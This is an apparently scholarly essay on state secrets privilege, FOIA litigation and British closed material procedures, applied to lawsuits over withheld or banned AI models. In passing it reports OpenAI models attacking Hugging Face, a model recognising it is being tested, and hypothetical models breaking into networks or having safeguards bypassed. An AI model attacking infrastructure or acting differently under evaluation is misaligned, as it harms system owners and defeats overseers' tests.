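Other families tried to avoid this result by collecting public evidence. *Lawrence Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1992), the Fifth Circuit's opinion in their case, records that they had 2,500 pages of it, including statements from the ship's former captain and two former General Dynamics employees. The government claimed no privilege over any of these pages. But according to the opinion, government lawyers privately gave the trial judge more material the day before the hearing, including the Navy's full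 investigation of the attack, and told the families' lawyers about the delivery the same day. The judge dismissed the case because a trial would require disclosing classified information, and the appeals court affirmed. The families had enough public material to argue about the weapon, but the court thought a full argument about how it should have performed would expose secrets.

A court may also dismiss a case because the defendant needs secret evidence. In 2003 an American Patriot missile struck a Navy fighter plane and killed its pilot, Nathan White. His widow sued Raytheon, the missile's maker. The Army claimed the privilege over the missile's design, performance and vulnerabilities, and over the rules for firing it. After reading a classified declaration, the judge thought White's widow might be able to make her case with unprivileged evidence, but still dismissed the suit in 2008 because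 Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing secrets.

The maker won all three cases, but the privilege does not always favour the defendant. In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to build a stealth aircraft, the A-12 Avenger. The companies fell behind, and in 1991 the Navy cancelled the contract and demanded the return of $1.35 billion it had paid. The companies blamed the delay on the Navy, which they said had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. If that was right, the cancellation was not their fault and the Navy owed them money. A lower court had at one stage awarded them $1.2 billion.

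The government claimed the privilege over the stealth technology, so no court could safely find out who had caused the delay. Scalia (2011), in *General Dynamics Corporation v. United States*, wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that both sides should be left where they had been on the day they came to court. The companies kept the $1.35 billion the government wanted back, but could not recover the $1.2 billion they sought.

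Such a rule treats the two sides equally only in a formal sense, because the result depends on who holds the money when the dispute begins. Suppose the Army pays a developer $50 million in advance for a model and then rejects it as unsafe on the basis of secret tests. If the tests are essential to both sides' arguments, the developer could keep the money. If the contract had made payment due on delivery, the developer would get nothing on the same evidence. The Court limited its ruling to government contracts in which both sides have enough evidence to go to trial but secrecy prevents a reliable judgment. Contractors can at least anticipate the problem when they negotiate the terms of payment, an opportunity the sailors' families did not have.

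### The 2022 rulings and later claims

In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court considered whether information can remain a state secret after it has become public. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish investigation into his alleged torture at a secret site in Poland. A European court had already found that the site existed, and a former Polish president had acknowledged it, but the US government had never confirmed it. The Court held that the government could still claim the state secrets privilege, because confirmation by insiders would remove the remaining doubt. It treated the contractors' testimony as equivalent to a disclosure by the CIA, even though neither man still worked for the agency.

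Under that reasoning, a leaked government test of an AI model might still be unavailable as evidence after a newspaper published it, and a private firm that had run the test for the government might be unable to confirm it.

In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), three Muslim men in California alleged that the FBI had spied on them because of their religion. A surveillance statute requires judges to review certain secret material privately when they decide whether surveillance was lawful. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this procedure does not replace the state secrets privilege, because Congress had not said it should. The Court left open whether the case had to be dismissed.

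An appeals court later revived some of the men's claims, saying the government had not yet shown that losing the secret evidence would deprive it of a valid defence. The government objected that a judge would then have to use privileged evidence to decide who was right, when that evidence should be excluded. On 6 April 2026 the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's decision without resolving that objection, according to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026). It sent the case back because the men's main source, a former FBI informant, had withdrawn his allegations. The Hill's *Supreme Court returns state-secrets privilege case to lower court* (2026) reported the men's reply that the withdrawal was not sworn.

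The unanswered question matters in AI disputes because, if a judge must check that a secret defence is valid, someone neutral will at least examine the evidence before the case ends. But if the government only has to show that the secret is relevant to a defence, a weak defence could end a case as easily as a strong one.

The Trump administration has also used the privilege to refuse questions from judges themselves. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg was trying to find out whether officials had disobeyed an order to stop deportation flights. Three cabinet officials gave sworn statements supporting the refusal to provide details (Faulders and Charalambous, 2025, *Administration invokes state secrets privilege to shield info on deportation flights*). Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, told NPR (2025) that the claim was notable because the judge had requested the information,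 rather than opposing lawyers.

Two months later the government claimed the privilege over its efforts to return Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a man it had deported to El Salvador. It argued that even telling the judge the details in private would endanger national security. Judge Paula Xinis called the explanation inadequate and compared it to "take my word for it", as *Judge: US claim of state secrets privilege in Kilmar Abrego Garcia case is 'inadequate'* (2025) reported. Just Security argued that the privilege could not apply in either dispute, because the government's own actions had already made the important facts public. This argument is stronger than Abu Zubaydah's, because the facts in his case had come from sources other than the government.

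The government has also used the privilege in a case about commercial software, defeating a patent and copyright suit over a program for identifying objects (Law360, *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*). But officials often cite national security to justify a decision without claiming the privilege, and judges can reject that argument as they would any other. In the California case over Anthropic's supply-chain designation, Judge Lin wrote that an empty appeal to national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (quoted in Ahmadi, 2026, *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic*).

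### How far judges should defer

Supporters of deference argue that judges are poorly placed to predict what a foreign intelligence service could learn from a document. A judge sees one case, while an agency knows what information its adversaries already have and what they lack. Supporters also argue that disclosure cannot be undone, whereas an unfair dismissal harms only the people in the lawsuit. Some judges add that the Constitution makes the President responsible for military and foreign affairs, and they give the government's predictions of harm the "utmost deference".

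The strongest reply is that the official making the claim may have something to hide besides the secret. Murphy argues in *The Chamber of Secrets* (2024) that courts have in effect stopped reviewing these claims since *Zubaydah*, and that this invites abuse. Murphy compares the result to the old English rule that judges could not question the Crown's objection to disclosure. Vinson drew on that rule in 1953, citing a House of Lords decision about the submarine *Thetis*, which sank during sea trials in 1939. The Lords abandoned the rule in 1968.

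Murphy goes too far in saying that review has ended. The *Zubaydah* majority avoided saying in general how much deference judges owe, and three years later Xinis refused to accept an unexplained claim. Still, the outcome depends heavily on which judge hears the case. In his *Zubaydah* dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that judges should often read the supporting evidence privately, and that code words could have protected the location while the contractors testified about the treatment.

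Members of Congress introduced versions of the State Secrets Protection Act between 2008 and 2016, but none became law. The 2008 Senate bill would have required judges to examine the evidence themselves and to order a redacted version or a summary where possible. A judge could have dismissed a case only after finding that no adequate substitute was possible. In *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, Fisher supported the bill before Congress and said that Congress was the right branch to set the rules. Fisher also wrote a book about *Reynolds*. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he thought the Court had at least two better options in 1953. It could have had the report read in private, or let the widows keep their award.

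The bill would probably have exposed the mistake in *Reynolds*, because a judge can see whether an accident report mentions secret electronics. It would help less with a test of an AI model, because a judge who reads the transcripts can tell whether they contain classified methods but may not know whether the test was any good. The requirement to look for substitutes could be more useful, since an agency can sometimes describe a result without revealing the methods behind it.

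### A lawsuit over a withheld model

Suppose a hospital chain sues an AI developer for exaggerating how well a model's safeguards work. The developer has withdrawn the model. An intelligence agency ran a classified test in which its staff got past the safeguards within an hour, and the hospital chain wants the results.

The developer cannot claim the privilege itself, but it can tell the agency about the lawsuit, and the agency can ask the government to intervene. If the judge accepts the government's claim, the hospital cannot use the test as evidence and may lose the case unless it can prove the weakness in another way. Even if the hospital has good evidence of its own, the developer may say that it needs the classified results to defend itself, perhaps because they show that only an expert with secret tools could exploit the weakness. The judge might then dismiss the case, as in the Patriot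 lawsuit, and the developer would win without anyone showing that its safeguards worked.

The hospital has one advantage over the families of the Stark's crew, because experts can run the same version of a model again, while nobody can repeat a missile attack under the same conditions. If the court orders the developer to give experts access, they may find a similar weakness using unclassified methods. But the possibility of a new test could also hurt the hospital. It weakens the hospital's argument that it needs the secret one, so the judge may examine the government's claim less closely. A new test also won't help if the dispute is about nuclear weapons and the questions themselves are classified.

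A party that already knows the secret might still be barred from using it in court. In *Doe v. CIA* (2009), a former CIA employee's wife knew some of the information the agency wanted to protect. An appeals court held that she had no right to use it to oppose the claim of privilege. Similarly, if a developer had received an agency's classified assessment of its model, its engineers might know what was wrong with the assessment but be unable to say so, even to the judge.

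When a company challenges a government ban on its product, the effect of a successful state secrets claim is less certain. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company. The department said it had relied on unclassified information, but that classified information also supported the decision. The courts dismissed Kaspersky's challenge on other grounds, so they did not have to decide what happens when a privileged document belongs in the administrative record. Elsea and Liu see two possibilities. The court could send the decision back to the agency because an incomplete record cannot be reviewed, or it could dismiss the challenge because the agency cannot defend itself without the secret. A developer would much prefer the first, since dismissal would leave the ban in force.

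The 2018 supply-chain act at issue in Anthropic's Washington case may not avoid the problem, even though it lets the government show classified evidence to the judges alone. Elsea and Liu think that, after *Fazaga*, the government could argue that the privilege still applies under the act. The government might then show the judges a secret test that supported an exclusion and withhold one that did not.

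When the government prosecutes someone, it can withhold evidence that might help the defendant only if it is prepared to let the defendant go free. Vinson refused to extend this rule to the widows because they were suing the government, which had agreed to such lawsuits only on its own terms. A developer charged with a crime could therefore force the government to disclose such evidence or drop the case, but a developer challenging a ban could not.

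## A judge who looks at the evidence alone

When a state secrets claim succeeds, neither side can use the evidence. A less drastic option is for the judge to read it in private.

A judge may look at a document alone only to check whether it should be secret. If it should not, the other side gets it and both sides argue about it in the usual way. But a judge may also use secret evidence to decide who wins, as the 2018 supply-chain act allows. The losing side then never learns what persuaded the judge and has no chance to correct a mistake.

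### From a sworn statement to the whole file

The least a court can ask for is an official's sworn statement describing the withheld material and the reasons for withholding it. Kwoka shows how little such a statement may contain. After the press reported covert American cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, the group Freedom Watch asked the Defense Department for the leaked information and for records of any investigation into the leak. The department refused to say whether it had any such records, which lawyers call a Glomar response. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit accepted its sworn explanation that an answer could reveal whether the United States conducts cyberattacks on Iran. Kwoka objects that this does not explain why the department would not say whether it had investigated the leak, since anyone would have expected an investigation. An agency could similarly refuse to say whether it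 had ever tested a particular AI model.

An itemised list of the withheld material gives the other side more to argue with. In 1973 the D.C. Circuit heard the case of Robert Vaughn, a law professor who wanted the government's evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The judges saw that Vaughn could not argue properly about documents that only the government had read. They required the agency to list each piece of material it was withholding and justify withholding it. Lawyers call such a list a Vaughn index. The other side can learn from it, for example, that an agency is treating a finished policy as a draft.

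Vaughn had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Congress amended the act in 1974 because the Supreme Court had left judges very little room to question national security claims. A judge may now read the disputed records in private and must decide the case afresh, with the burden of proof on the agency. Formally, this is much stricter than the usual review of an agency's decision, but according to the scholars Kwoka cites, judges rarely overrule officials who say that disclosure would harm national security.

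A judge who has too many records to read can look at a sample. When the Washington Post sought records of the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, the judge faced about 14,000 pages and appointed a special master (an outsider who handles part of a case for the court) to draw a sample. Suppose a judge picks 50 of 1,000 withheld documents at random and finds that 5 should have been public. The best estimate is that the agency wrongly withheld 10 per cent of the 1,000, though the true figure could plausibly be from 3 to 22 per cent.

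Sampling is a good way to measure how careless an agency has been, but it can easily miss a single decisive document. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face in July. If just one of 1,300 transcripts explained what had gone wrong, a random sample of 50 would have about a 4 per cent chance of including it.

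A judge can also order the agency to black out the secret passages and release the rest. The Freedom of Information Act requires this wherever the agency can reasonably separate the two. Redaction suits a rulebook better than a test report, because a reader can follow most rules with a few paragraphs missing but can learn almost nothing from a score without seeing the test questions.

Finally, the government may give the judge everything and the other side nothing, as it did in the case of the CIA employee's wife who could not use secrets she already knew. According to the Second Circuit's *Doe v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2009), her lawyer had written the complaint himself, but once the CIA had redacted it, the government would not let him see the full version again. The CIA's director said that even a sealed description for the lawyer would reveal the secrets. The trial judge privately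 read the full complaint and a classified statement, then dismissed the case.

### The suit over the White House testing framework

A current lawsuit shows how these tools apply to AI. It concerns the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, which President Trump's Executive Order 14409 called for separately from the classified process for measuring hacking ability. Under the framework, developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a new model, and selected "trusted partners" would get it before the general public. The order does not call for the framework to be classified. The official who announced on 3 August that it was finished reportedly acknowledged that it was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies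 would see the details.

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for the text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the framework. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the group asked the same questions about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and requested a Vaughn index, which lists anything withheld and the reasons for withholding it.

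The group sued on 1 September, having received no records. It argued that the information would soon be out of date because companies release new models every few weeks or months. Protect Democracy (2026) proposed an order requiring the records and an index by 30 September. In mid-September the group narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), part of the White House, replied for all four agencies that it had found 30 records (60 pages) and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

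Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index. The government relied on four exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information protected by another statute, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers certain privileged communications, including advice to the President, internal deliberations and lawyers' advice.

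| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed | What a judge could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | Who classified this, and when? |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 | Did nobody write down the legal basis for the programmes after May? |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | Could the agencies black out the names and release the rest? |

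The claim that the framework is classified looks weak, given what the official said in August. The government may have classified it since then. President Obama's order on classification allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official, so the government should be able to say who directed it and when. Or only a few passages may be classified, but then the agencies would need another reason to withhold the rest. The government also told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. That phrase matches none of the order's three levels (damage, serious damage and exceptionally grave damage), so a judge could reasonably ask which one applies.

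It is also unclear whether the other exemptions apply. The 2015 act protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government, which does not obviously include rules the government wrote itself. The protection for internal deliberations covers drafts and advice but generally not policies that officials have adopted. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also requested the framework and argued that ONCD and the agencies carrying it out "do not have executive privilege", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

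Hammond may be too confident. The presidential communications privilege can cover finished documents, and ONCD is part of the President's office. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that privilege for an unclassified Obama directive on foreign aid, because the White House had circulated it widely within the government as working guidance. Sharing the framework with private companies makes confidentiality even harder to claim.

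The government has a stronger case for withholding the other records. A draft order that includes discussions with the Justice Department's lawyers is the kind of record Exemption 5 protects. The government says the trusted partners' names came from confidential customer lists, and companies commonly treat such lists as secret. But the draft is the only record it identified on legal authority, and it predates both GOLD EAGLE and the finished framework. Either officials launched two programmes without writing down their legal basis, or the search missed records. The index also lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

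A judge could now order a more detailed explanation or a wider search, and could read all 60 pages in an afternoon. The judge could then uphold the exemptions, order the agencies to release redacted versions, or order full disclosure. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions when it reported on the index on 6 November.

Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the public would still know little about whether any model is dangerous. The group says it does not want the classified benchmarks or the thresholds for deciding which models the framework covers. A win could reveal how a model enters the review and who gets early access, which would be worth knowing, but not whether the tests are any good. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that outsiders do not know who the evaluators are or whether their assumptions are sound. It accepts that some details of the tests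 should stay secret, but sees no reason to hide definitions and criteria. The administration's defenders cite national security and say that the document is still changing. The first is a reason to withhold particular passages and the second is a reason to date the published version, but neither obviously justifies withholding all seven pages.

### Secret evidence against companies and detainees

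The stakes are higher when the government uses secret evidence against someone. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, in and around airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. His order cited credible evidence of a threat to national security but did not reveal that evidence.

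The law barred courts from reviewing the President's findings. But in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the D.C. Circuit held that it could review the procedure, and that the government had deprived Ralls of its property without due process. The court said officials should have told the company what they planned to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but that Ralls had no right to the classified evidence. The parties settled in 2015, and no court decided whether the wind farms were a danger.

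If the government bans a model and the ban deprives the developer of property, the developer could use *Ralls* to demand the unclassified part of the case against it. If the evidence is a jailbreak that another company found, the unclassified part could be everything the developer needs. If the evidence is a classified test by an intelligence agency, the developer might get only a covering letter. The government can therefore disclose less by relying on classified sources. Some courts go further than *Ralls*. In 2012 a federal appeals court in California held that the Treasury should have considered giving an Islamic charity an unclassified summary of the secret evidence against it, or letting a lawyer with security clearance read that evidence.

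*Ralls* also matters less if the company can respond only after the decision, and the same court excused that delay in Anthropic's Washington case. Judge Henderson, who wrote the *Ralls* opinion, dissented in that case, though mainly on another point.

The dispute over TikTok came closer to a ruling on secret evidence. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the video app in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok challenged the law in the D.C. Circuit. In July the government filed a heavily redacted defence and asked to give the judges the classified parts without showing them to TikTok. TikTok objected that it could not answer evidence it had not seen, and proposed instead that the court appoint a special master to deal with the classified material.

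The judges upheld the law in December and said they had relied only on the public filings. These included the government's admission that it had no specific intelligence that China had forced TikTok to manipulate what Americans saw. The court thought the risk that China might do so in future was enough to justify the law. In January 2025 the Supreme Court also upheld the law without considering the classified evidence. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that he was pleased the Court had not considered that evidence, because secret evidence in court raised obvious constitutional concerns. He pointed to the usual rule that the government must show people the evidence against them so they can try to disprove it.

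No court decided whether the classified material was accurate, or whether TikTok should have had a way to answer it. The government won on a prediction about what China could do, and judges tend to defer to officials on such predictions. By contrast, a claim that a model broke into a network last Tuesday is either true or false, and the public record may contain nothing about it, so a court may find it much harder to avoid the secret evidence.

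Judges have sometimes read such evidence and found it too weak. Huzaifa Parhat, a member of China's Uyghur minority, had been a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay since 2002. A military tribunal found that he was an enemy combatant because of his links to a Uyghur group that it believed was associated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The evidence about the group came largely from four American intelligence documents. In *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), a panel of the D.C. Circuit read them and found that they repeatedly described events as having "reportedly" happened or as suspected by unnamed people. The documents gave no source for most of this information. Parhat argued that it came from the Chinese government, which had its own reasons to call Uyghurs terrorists.

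The government replied that the claims were reliable because several documents repeated them. Judge Merrick Garland compared this argument to the Bellman in Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, who believes that anything he says three times is true, and pointed out that all the documents might have relied on the same source. The court held that the government must present its evidence in a form that lets a judge assess its reliability. It ordered the government to release Parhat, transfer him or hold a new tribunal. Parhat went to Bermuda in 2009.

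The same rule would help with AI evaluations. An agency might report that a model "is assessed to" give serious help with biological weapons, and cite two other agencies' reports. A judge needs no scientific training to ask whether all three reports rely on one experiment. But Parhat's case is an imperfect example of a judge working alone, because his lawyers had security clearance, had seen the classified record, had argued about it in court and had supplied the theory about China. Parhat himself could not see the record.

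The same court was more trusting three years later. In *Latif v. Obama* (2011), about a Yemeni prisoner, it held by two votes to one that judges should presume that an intelligence report accurately records what its source said, unless the prisoner can show otherwise. The dissenting judge, David Tatel, objected that officials had produced this report in the confusion of war, by a process that nobody had explained to the court. Under a similar presumption about an AI test, a judge would have to assume that the agency had recorded the model's answers correctly, but not that its conclusions were right.

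### Whether a judge could spot a bad evaluation

Suppose an agency privately tells a judge that a withheld model broke into 14 of 20 test networks, and the law allows a ban if the model can break into at least 10. The report looks careful, with a table of results and a description of each network. But in nine of the 14 successes, the model found the administrator's password in a file the test's designers had left behind by mistake. Without those nine, it succeeded only five times, and the ban should fail. An engineer from the developer would probably notice the password when reading the transcripts. A judge who sees only the report could not notice it, and one who gets all 20 transcripts may have to read thousands of pages of computer commands to find it.

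Other flaws are easier to see. A judge can notice that the report omits the model's version, that the figures don't fully support the conclusion, or that the agency never tested an older model for comparison. Judges find such failures of reasoning and record-keeping in all kinds of cases. A judge is much less likely to notice that a grading program counted refusals as successes, or that the model recognised it was being tested.

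Judges who hear only the government have missed serious errors even in subjects they know well. In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained four successive orders to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign, from a court that normally hears only the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. For example, the FBI had not told the judges that another US agency had approved Page as a contact for several years, which might have explained some of his meetings with Russians. The court had experienced judges and its own legal staff, but they could not see what the FBI had left out. The case may have been unusually bad, since the department later checked 29 other applications and reported only two material errors.

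A judge may also stop trying to find errors. Kwoka reports that courts commonly uphold a Glomar response if the government's reason seems "logical" or "plausible". The Second Circuit has held that once a sworn statement is adequate on its face, a judge should not investigate further. Outsiders can look for signs of this in a ruling. The judge may repeat the government's wording, accept one stock justification for dozens of different records, or decline to open a file of only 60 pages. It is also suspicious if a court has never ordered the release of even a paragraph, though the agency may have been right every time. A judge who has reviewed the evidence properly can usually say in public what he or she read, what questions the government had to answer and whether the answers changed anything.

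Defenders of private review reply that judges have more power than they tend to use. Judges can order a fuller statement, or question the testers under oath in a closed hearing. A judge with no technical training could ask how many attempts the testers made, who graded the answers, how older models did and whether the agency had discarded any results. The judge could also ask to see three successes and three failures in full. In the invented case above, there was a 97 per cent chance that three successes picked at random would include at least one with the leaked password, although the judge would still have had to notice it. If the agency could not answer these questions, *Parhat* would be a good reason to give its report little weight.

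Judges can also appoint a neutral expert or a special advocate, who is a security-cleared lawyer arguing for the excluded side. They could compare a secret result with public benchmarks, but these may become scarcer. Senator Budd (2026) wrote to ask about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal unit that tests AI models, had received orders to stop publishing its findings.

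Kwoka doubts that urging judges to be stricter will achieve much. Drawing on cognitive psychology, she argues that people who hear only one side have trouble imagining what the other would have said, so reforms should change what the judge gets to hear. The leaked password supports her view, because a judge can ask whether anything went wrong with the test and the agency can honestly answer that it knows of nothing.

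## Special advocates and security-cleared lawyers

British courts can consider secret evidence in a closed material procedure, in which the excluded party and its own lawyers never see the evidence. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate normally attends in their place to challenge it. Canada has a similar system. The United States more often vets a party's own lawyers and lets them read the secret evidence, but rarely in the kinds of lawsuit an AI developer would bring.

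### Why Britain needed a statute

British governments used to protect secrets in civil cases mainly through public interest immunity, which removes evidence from a case much as the American state secrets privilege does.

Bisher al-Rawi and other former prisoners at Guantánamo Bay sued the British intelligence agencies over their alleged part in the men's detention and mistreatment. The government wanted to defend itself by showing the judge secret evidence in a closed hearing. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not order such a hearing in an ordinary claim for damages unless Parliament gave them the power. Lord Kerr wrote that a judge who sees everything will not necessarily reach a fairer result, because "evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead."

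The government had already settled the men's claims in 2010. Ministers complained that they had to pay people whose claims they might have defeated, and Parliament responded by passing the *Justice and Security Act 2013*. In the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge who reviewed how the act was working, recalls that the government had offered a choice between "justice through a closed material procedure or no justice at all".

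In *Legislative Scrutiny*, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was not persuaded that many civil cases needed the procedure. The law reform charity JUSTICE calls it inherently unfair. It is less fair than an open trial, but no court ever ruled on what had gone wrong in the American lawsuits over the Phalanx and Patriot weapons, and a closed hearing would have let a judge do so.

### From the application to two judgments

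Suppose a British minister bans a model because of a secret test, and the developer challenges the ban in the High Court. The minister first asks the court for a declaration allowing applications to withhold material in the case. Before granting it, the judge must be satisfied that the minister has considered claiming public interest immunity, that a party would otherwise have to disclose material damaging to national security, and that a closed procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. The minister can rely on a selection of the secret material at this stage. The judge may refuse even if the conditions are met, but Ouseley found that no judge had done so.

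The government then gives the judge and the special advocate all relevant material, including anything that helps the developer. The developer gets only the parts that the government considers safe to disclose. The advocate lists further passages that the developer should see, the government replies, and the judge settles any remaining disagreements.

The judge must let the government withhold a passage if disclosing it would damage national security, however useful the passage would be to the developer. The main exception is that the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights can require disclosure despite the damage. If the judge refuses permission to withhold a passage, the government may still keep it secret but cannot then rely on it. If the passage would have helped the developer, the judge can order the government to concede the relevant point. The government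 told Ouseley that it had never withheld material after a judge refused permission.

Everyone attends the open sessions of the trial, but only the special advocate represents the developer in the closed ones. The judge writes an open judgment and, where necessary, a closed one that the developer never reads. The security services check the open judgment before its release, and the advocate can argue that parts of the closed judgment belong in the open one.

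Special advocates have already taken part in a company's challenge to a national security order. LetterOne, an investment group, brought the first court challenge under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, contesting an order to sell its shares in a broadband company. The government was worried about the group's ultimate owners, who included Russians under sanctions, according to Shoosmiths' *Judicial review mandates full divestment of broadband company shares for national security*. Special advocates examined the secret evidence, and the High Court dismissed the claim, according to Bird & Bird's *High Court draws the line in first NSIA judicial review proceedings*. LetterOne appealed.

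The High Court gave its two judgments in November 2024, 19 months after the minister asked for a closed procedure. A Northern Ireland case about wrongful arrests took more than nine years from the same kind of request. An AI developer would probably replace its model several times in even 19 months.

### What changes once the advocate has read the evidence

The Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, appoints the special advocate. The excluded party can ask for a particular person, but the advocate owes it none of a lawyer's ordinary duties to a client. Officials also run a "taint check" to see whether the advocate knows secrets from an earlier case that might slip out in conversation. A lawyer who had learned a lot about AI testing in one closed case might therefore be unable to act in the next.

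Until the government hands over the closed material, the advocate can talk freely to the developer and its lawyers. After that, the developer can still send the advocate anything it likes, but the advocate needs permission to send back more than an acknowledgement. The government sees each proposed message and can object, and the judge settles any dispute. The two sides have also developed a confidential channel, in which officials outside the government's litigation team check messages so that the government's lawyers do not read the advocate's advice. If a party has two special advocates, one can delay reading the closed material and keep talking to the party.

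In the closed hearing, the advocate has most of a normal lawyer's powers, including questioning the government's witnesses and calling evidence. The advocate also negotiates the gist, a summary of the secret evidence that the excluded party can use to respond.

In the invented test from the previous section, a model broke into 14 of 20 networks, nine of them with a password left in a file. The government might first offer to say that "a test found the model capable of attacking networks", which is too vague for the developer to answer. The advocate asks for the version, the score and a description of the networks. The government agrees to the first two, but says a description would reveal which systems it is worried about. The developer then learns that the June version broke into 14 of 20 simulated networks.

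Judges can also approve questions that point the excluded party towards an issue without disclosing the evidence. For example, the advocate could ask the developer whether the model tends to search files for stored passwords. If the developer replied that it does so constantly, and explained what this looks like in a transcript, the advocate could then find the nine bad results. But the advocate would have to suspect a problem with passwords to think of the question, and a lawyer reading the transcripts may not.

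### How much the excluded side must be told

*Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009) set the minimum that a suspect must be told. AF and two other men were under control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects without a criminal trial. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, followed a recent European ruling and held that a suspect must learn enough about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions. The details and sources can stay secret, but a hearing is unfair if the suspect gets only general assertions and the decisive evidence is withheld from him. The government later revoked AF's order rather than tell him more.

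Less disclosure can be enough when someone's liberty is not at stake. Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, lost his security clearance after the police arrested his brother and cousin in a terrorism investigation. He sued for discrimination. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court held, with only Lord Kerr dissenting, that he had no automatic right to the level of detail required in *AF*.

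A developer fighting a ban would fall somewhere between the two. In 2010 the Court of Appeal applied the *AF* standard to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had cut off from Britain's financial markets. But Ouseley reports that judges have commonly declined to apply it under the 2013 act to people who bring claims against the government, as the developer would. The developer could argue that an order to stop selling its main product is closer to the bank's treatment than to a vetting dispute. If that argument failed, it might have to respond to the results of a test without being told its score.

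When Bank Mellat's case reached the Supreme Court in 2013, the government said the court could not decide the appeal properly without reading a closed judgment from the trial. A majority ruled that the court had the power to do so, and it held its first closed hearing. The secret material made no difference to the outcome, and the court quashed the order because the Treasury had no good reason to single out one bank and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Lord Neuberger warned that appeal judges should hold closed hearings only when strictly necessary. A judge in an AI case could usefully start by asking whether the public evidence is enough to decide it, as the American courts did with TikTok.

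### The Ouseley review and the special advocates' complaints

Ouseley counted 54 applications for a closed procedure between 2013 and 2018, including 19 in Northern Ireland. Judges granted nearly all of the 54. Use has since varied a lot from year to year. The Ministry of Justice recorded 13 applications in the year to June 2025 (*Report on the use of closed material procedure*, 2026) and 38 the year before. Judges revoked no declarations in either year.

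Ouseley concluded that the act was doing what Parliament wanted, because without it most of the cases could not have gone ahead, or the government would have had to settle them. The government does not always win. In 2019 the Campaign Against Arms Trade persuaded the Court of Appeal that ministers had unlawfully approved arms exports to Saudi Arabia. Ouseley thought the campaign won only because the judges could see closed evidence of how officials had made the decisions. Without that evidence, the court would have presumed that the officials had acted properly.

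Ouseley had less evidence on how well the procedure resolves disputed facts. No claim for damages had gone to trial by the time he reported, and all but one had settled. In judicial reviews, judges usually decide whether an official had reasonable grounds, so they had little experience of using the 2013 act to decide a factual question such as whether a test was sound.

The special advocates told Ouseley that communication with their clients worked badly. Officials often missed a 24-hour target for clearing even routine procedural messages, and tended to withhold whole documents and leave the advocates to argue for the disclosure of each passage. Officials also seemed more willing to let an advocate tell a client that the closed case looked weak than that it looked strong. The government complained that advocates were using these messages to try to get secret material disclosed. Ouseley could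 not tell who was at fault.

Of the special advocates' complaints, the one about experts matters most for AI. Special advocates may call expert witnesses, but they said this power was "largely illusory". They had used it in only one case under the act, brought by people who said they had been secret informants in Afghanistan. Ouseley recorded the complaint but made no recommendation about it. The advocates also wanted to instruct experts who would see only the open evidence, and he replied that the party's ordinary lawyers could do that. Such experts would not help with an AI test if the transcripts were closed, because they could not read them.

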